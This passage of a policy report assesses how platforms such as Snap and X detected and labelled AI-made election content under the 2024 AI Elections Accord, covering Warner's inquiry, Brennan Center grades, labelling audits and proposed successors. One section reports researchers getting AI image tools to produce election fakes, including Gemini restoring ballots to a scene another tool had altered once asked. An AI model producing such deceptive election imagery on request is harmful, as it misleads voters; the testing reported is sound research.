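Snap's head of platform policy, Kip Wainscott, described the company's approach in an April 2024 letter published as *Sharing our response to Civil Society Groups on election integrity*. Snap applied the same rules to AI-made and other content. It moderated content before showing it to a large audience, and it removed harmful deceptive content instead of labelling it. According to the Brennan Center's summary of Snap's reply to Warner, the company did not try to detect AI-generated content and was only considering whether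 to read C2PA metadata. Political ads were an exception, as people reviewed every one, including for misleading use of AI.

There is a good case for removing false content regardless of how it was made. If a video gives the wrong polling date, voters may miss the election whether an AI model or an actor read out the date. A reviewer can look up the correct date and remove the video without knowing which it was. The same rule covers cheapfakes, which the accord's definition leaves out. Snap also avoided much of the false-alarm problem by reviewing only content on its way to a large audience.

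The argument is much weaker for impersonation. A reviewer might hear a recording of a candidate admitting to buying votes, which would be important news if genuine but which Snap should remove if AI made it. The reviewer can't judge the harm without knowing whether the recording is real, and a good fake may well pass as real, as many did with the student volunteers in *DF26*. Looking for the source may not help, because a supposedly leaked recording may not have one that the reviewer can check.

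Snap partly addressed this problem by broadly limiting the spread of news and political information that didn't come from trusted publishers. A supposed leak from an unknown account would reach few people even if the reviewer believed it. This could protect voters without any AI detection, but it would also hold back genuine revelations from ordinary users. It would not help if a trusted publisher was fooled or partisan, and a media outlet posted the suspected fake of two Kurdish politicians on Facebook.

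Snap's figures don't show how many fakes circulated on its platform. Wainscott wrote that harmful false information made up 0.0038% of the content Snap acted against in the first half of 2023, but that figure covers only what Snap caught and predates the accord. After the European elections of June 2024, Snap (2024) reported that it had not verified any of the content people reported as misinformation. That could mean that few fakes circulated or that reviewers believed the ones they saw.

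Snap's pledge also covered detecting deceptive AI content, but a company that doesn't check whether content is AI-made can't say how much of it was deceptive AI content. Snap no longer treats all content alike. In July 2026, as Search Engine Journal reported, it stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its public video feed. Snap presented this as a way to favour creative work by real people, but enforcing the rule requires it to identify AI-made videos. Because the rule covers only wholly AI-generated videos, Snap could still recommend one that puts a cloned voice over real campaign footage, as the Harris video did.

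### X's labels in 2025 and 2026

After the accord expired, X first changed its rules. In a filing to California covering the second half of 2024, X reported that it had merged its synthetic media rule into a broader policy on authenticity without changing the wording. In January 2026 Musk announced a "Manipulated media" warning for edited or fake images, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Social Media Today reported that in February 2026 X was still developing the switch Fernández had mentioned in June 2024, which would let users label their own AI posts.

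On 3 March 2026, X began requiring people who earn money from their posts to label AI videos of armed conflict. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* called this X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content. The rule did not cover election fakes. The penalty for breaking it was a 90-day loss of income from posts. According to 404 Media (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company would find violations through Community Notes or through metadata and other signals from AI tools.

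Later that month, users noticed that X was automatically adding a "Made with AI" label to some images. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) describes a test with one image each from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the chatbot built into X. X labelled only the ChatGPT image, missing even the one from its own chatbot. Three images are far too few to estimate an error rate. The notification's internal name contains "C2PA", which suggests that X reads Content Credentials at upload, before it strips them. But Gemini's images carry such data too, and some users complained of labels on posts made without AI, so X's method remains unclear.

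By November 2026 X was relying more on automatic tagging, which its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, said was much faster. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was developing labels that tell creators why its system flagged a post, so that they can dispute mistakes and help train the system. This feedback should reduce false alarms, but it will do little to reveal missed fakes, because creators have no reason to report their own unlabeled fakes.

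## How outsiders judged the signatories

Senator Warner in 2024 and the Brennan Center in February 2025 each tried to assess the signatories as a group, relying on what the companies wrote about themselves. From October 2025, journalists tested the platforms directly by posting AI content and counting the labels the platforms applied.

### Warner's inquiry

Warner gave the companies ten days to answer his letters of 14 May 2024. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) lists 26 recipients, every signatory except Zefr, an advertising technology firm. Warner asked about the platforms' classifiers, whether companies had developed widely available tools to identify and track AI content, and whether platforms were sharing information about what they detected. He also asked them to commit to a common database of content that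 broke their rules.

A shared database could have made up for some of the weakness of classifiers by letting every platform search for copies of a fake as soon as one of them had identified it. TikTok already searched for copies of videos it had removed, and X attached notes to matching images, but each company did this only on its own service.

When Senator Mark Warner's office released the companies' replies in August, he saw "promising avenues" for cooperation but criticised a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He said few of them gave users a clear way to report impersonation. With the US election less than 100 days away, he was also deeply concerned that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful AI content.

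Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply to Warner's letter. None of the four runs a large social platform, so their silence matters little for Commitment 3. At the September hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Warner complained that some companies had "simply ignored even responding". He separately criticised X for not sending a witness, although X had answered the letter.

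The inquiry produced much of the public record of the platforms' methods. But Warner did not ask how many fakes a company had found, how often its detectors were wrong or how much it thought it had missed, so a company could have answered all nine questions in full without revealing whether its detection worked. Most of the replies came about five months before the US election, so they could not cover the period when detection mattered most to American voters.

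### The Brennan Center's grades

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded all 27 signatories on each of the eight commitments. The center reviewed companies' statements to Warner, their September 2024 posts on the accord's website and their replies to the center's request that December. For each commitment, it rated what a company said in each source as "met", "partially met" or "not met", or as "not applicable" if the company's products made the commitment irrelevant. The company's final grade was the best of the three ratings.

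The center found that 85% of companies had given Warner some information. This matches 22 of his 26 recipients if Microsoft's reply also counts for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. Fewer than half posted an update in September, and twelve answered the center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments, and even in the letters to Warner the average was 75%. A company could address a commitment by giving some information about it, so these percentages measure how much companies reported, not how much they did.

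The Brennan Center published its ratings in a long table, with reasons for many of them. These are the final grades for Commitment 3:

| Grade | Large social platforms | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Met (12) | Google (YouTube), LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok | Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, McAfee, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, Truepic |
| Partially met (9) | Snap, X | Adobe, IBM, Inflection, Intuit, LG AI Research, Trend Micro, TrueMedia.org |
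| Not met (4) | None | GitHub, NetApp, Nota, Zefr |
| Not applicable (2) | None | Arm, Gen |

The accord limits Commitment 3 to content on the signatories' own distribution platforms. Yet six of the twelve companies that "met" it had no large public platform in 2024: Anthropic, ElevenLabs, McAfee, OpenAI, Stability AI and Truepic. (Amazon is a borderline case because it owns the streaming service Twitch.) Anthropic earned its grade for systems that detect misuse of its chatbot and recognise questions about elections, and McAfee for releasing a fake-audio detector. Both measures may have helped voters, but neither involved searching for deceptive posts on the company's own platform.

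OpenAI's grade is the hardest to defend. Its first two reports described a classifier for images made by the company's own generator, and the center rated both "partially met". The center rated OpenAI's later email "met", although the evidence it listed under Commitment 3 was a policy on disclosing security vulnerabilities and the automatic refusal of prohibited prompts. OpenAI's final grade was "met" because the center kept the best rating.

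GitHub, where programmers share code, got "not met" because it described no detection methods. It hosts public uploads, but they are mostly software rather than the videos and recordings the pledge covered. A grade of "not applicable", which the chip designer Arm received, would have been at least as reasonable.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated commitments "not met" when companies did not report on them. According to its appendix on method, 65.5% of these ratings arose because a company had filed no report, and the other 34.5% because a report did not address the commitment, so the center never based the rating on a finding that a company's detection had failed. Zefr received "not met" on Commitment 3 after filing nothing, but Warner's office had never contacted it.

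The grade "partially met" covered very different companies. Snap had told Warner that it did not try to detect AI content, while TrueMedia.org ran ten AI models to detect it. The center marked TrueMedia.org down for not specifically discussing election content. McAfee and Trend Micro had not yet released their deepfake detectors when they wrote to Warner. McAfee reported its release in September and rose to "met", while Trend Micro filed no further report and stayed at "partially met".

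The center accepted the companies' claims in good faith without checking them. It gave "met" to companies that claimed to do most of the things the accord lists as examples, and was more lenient where the accord's wording is optional, as with "might include" in Commitment 3. This is a fair reading of a vague pledge, but it rewards companies for listing more methods. A platform with five methods that found almost nothing could get a better grade than one with a single excellent classifier.

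Among the six large social platforms, the grades separate the four that described specific ways of identifying AI content from the two that did not. They cannot be used to rank those four or to tell whether any of them found deceptive AI election content. The center acknowledged that outsiders often could not verify the companies' progress. It proposed that the signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts.

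### Tests on the platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials identifying it as AI-made, and uploaded it to eight major platforms using the default settings. Only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. All eight platforms removed the credentials. One video is not enough to reliably estimate any platform's success rate, but the result suggests that platforms generally remove the credentials.

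Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest, which had not signed the accord, did best at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

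In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta AI marked its images with a metadata field that IPTC defines and did not seem to add Content Credentials. The other platforms may not have been checking for that field, which would be much easier to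 fix than a weak classifier.

These tests were easy because the content came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Automatic labelling would probably do worse on unmarked fakes.

However, a platform may have detected content that it did not label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read Content Credentials internally without showing users the result. The audits therefore measured labelling, which belongs partly to Commitment 4, and a platform's detection could have been better than its score. The success rates also do not measure how often the platforms put AI labels on genuine photographs.

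All three tests also came after the pledge had lapsed, so they show what the platforms could do later, not whether they complied in 2024. Still, a platform that missed most marked content in late 2025 probably missed most of it in 2024 too, when it had only just begun to read the markers, unless it had cut back on detection since.

The Brennan Center tested AI tools rather than platforms before the US midterms of November 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study that ran from February to August, with follow-up tests in October. Every image, video or audio tool tested produced convincing false content. The fakes included a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. None of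 these needs to show a recognisable politician or official, so the accord's definition might not have covered them.

The researchers then gave the fakes back to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made. A voter who saw an unlabelled fake therefore could not safely rely on a chatbot to expose it, though the test did not measure the platforms' own systems.

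AI companies' safeguards were also uneven. By October, ChatGPT was responding to prompts about election fraud with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Runway replaced the ballots in one requested scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. Platforms therefore could not rely on AI companies to stop such images before anyone posted them.

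### How much deception there was in 2024

Patchy detection does less harm if there are few fakes to find. In October 2024, the Munich Security Conference, which had hosted the accord's launch, published *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler. It concluded that AI disinformation had so far had a "negligible" impact on that year's elections.

Carr and Köhler based this judgment partly on the small number of known cases. Campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used a lot of AI, but mostly not to deceive. For example, it let candidates speak to voters in languages the candidates did not know. In Britain, only a handful of AI items went viral. Most disinformation still took ordinary forms, such as misleading edits of genuine videos. Carr and Köhler also compared election results with opinion polls and found no clear sign that AI had swung any result.

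The comparison with polls is a weak test. If a fake changed people's minds before the last polls, those polls would already include its effect, and a small shift would be indistinguishable from normal polling error. The count of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody exposed. The analysis also stopped in September, before the US election and the Romanian Constitutional Court's annulment of a presidential election. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) notes that the Romanian court cited extensive use of AI, although its decision responded to evidence of wider Russian interference. Still, the general conclusion seems right, because a large number of effective fakes would have been hard to overlook.

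Carr and Köhler thought new laws and company safeguards, including the accord, had probably made deception harder, but they called the early results "somewhat piecemeal". They also thought that campaigns feared for their reputations, that most voters had already made up their minds and that older methods of deception still worked well enough. They did not separate the effects of these causes, most of which have nothing to do with platforms, so their findings don't show that the platforms' detection worked.

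The Brennan Center agreed that the worst had not happened and that no direct evidence showed AI disinformation changing the outcome of a major election. But it argued that the threat was "far from overstated", because measurable effects leave out the slower damage to the information voters rely on. It expected the tactics of 2024 to be just the beginning. Carr and Köhler also warned against complacency, so the two sides disagree less about the future than about how much weight to give damage in 2024 that nobody could measure.

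A better reason to care about detection, even when fakes are rare, is that politicians can deny real evidence once people know that convincing fakes exist. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". Carr and Köhler describe an Indian candidate who claimed that a recording of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. Intact provenance data could help prove that such a recording is genuine, but a classifier that wrongly flagged it would support the false denial.

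The restraint that Carr and Köhler saw among American campaigns seems to have weakened since. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the 2026 ads they tracked did not disclose that they used AI. Not all AI-generated ads are deceptive, but as they become common, platforms will find it harder to pick out the ones that are.

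### Calls for a new pledge

As the accord's term ended in February 2025, Just Security's article called for a longer-lasting successor with stable staffing, better access for researchers and firmer transparency commitments. It recommended following the Santa Clara Principles, standards under which platforms disclose how accurate their automated decisions are. The signatories had not published such figures for election fakes in 2024.

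Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies on 16 March 2026, before the midterms, and his office published the full text in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). The list of recipients named Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap, Pinterest, Reddit and Musk's AI company xAI, but not X. Warner called the accord and similar voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also counted them among the few meaningful protections in place.

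His requests to platforms were much more precise than Commitment 3. He urged them to screen uploads for Content Credentials and watermarks, and to use classifiers or outside detection services for media that carried neither. A platform that relied only on markers could have satisfied Commitment 3 but not this request. He also asked for a public database of AI-made or manipulated media that broke a platform's rules, especially media about elections. The database would let outsiders study what the platforms had caught, but as in 2024, he did not ask for error rates.

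Twenty-four civil society organisations published an open letter on 17 June 2026, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. That wording suggests the signatories had not jointly renewed it by then. The organisations complained that several platforms had rolled back their election programmes and were relying on tools such as Community Notes instead of professional fact-checking.

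They also asked every platform to report, before and after the November elections, how many election-related problems it had found and whether users or automatic systems had found them. Anyone could use those numbers to calculate a proactive removal rate for election content alone, but not recall.

Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Meta intended to identify AI content in ordinary posts through the C2PA standard, much as it had in 2024. YouTube had opened its likeness detection tool to politicians. This improves on its 2024 approach because the tool can help a politician find a fake that the uploader did not disclose. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its election commitments.

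Some governments have turned parts of the voluntary system into law, starting mainly with rules for the makers of AI tools. California's AI Transparency Act, which was in effect by October 2026, requires AI companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. Ahmed reports that chatbots still failed to spot AI images after the law took effect. Carr and Köhler noted that in the EU, the Digital Services Act already regulated deceptive content and the AI Act added requirements for generative AI. Companies also report under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, though Microsoft's report included no count of election fakes.

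In these accounts, the closest legal counterpart to Commitment 3 for platforms is a duty California adopted in October 2025. According to The Washington Post, large platforms will have to make "conspicuously available" any information indicating that AI generated or altered a piece of content. That should stop them from hiding or discarding Content Credentials, as all eight platforms in the Post's test did, but it would do little about fakes uploaded without such information.
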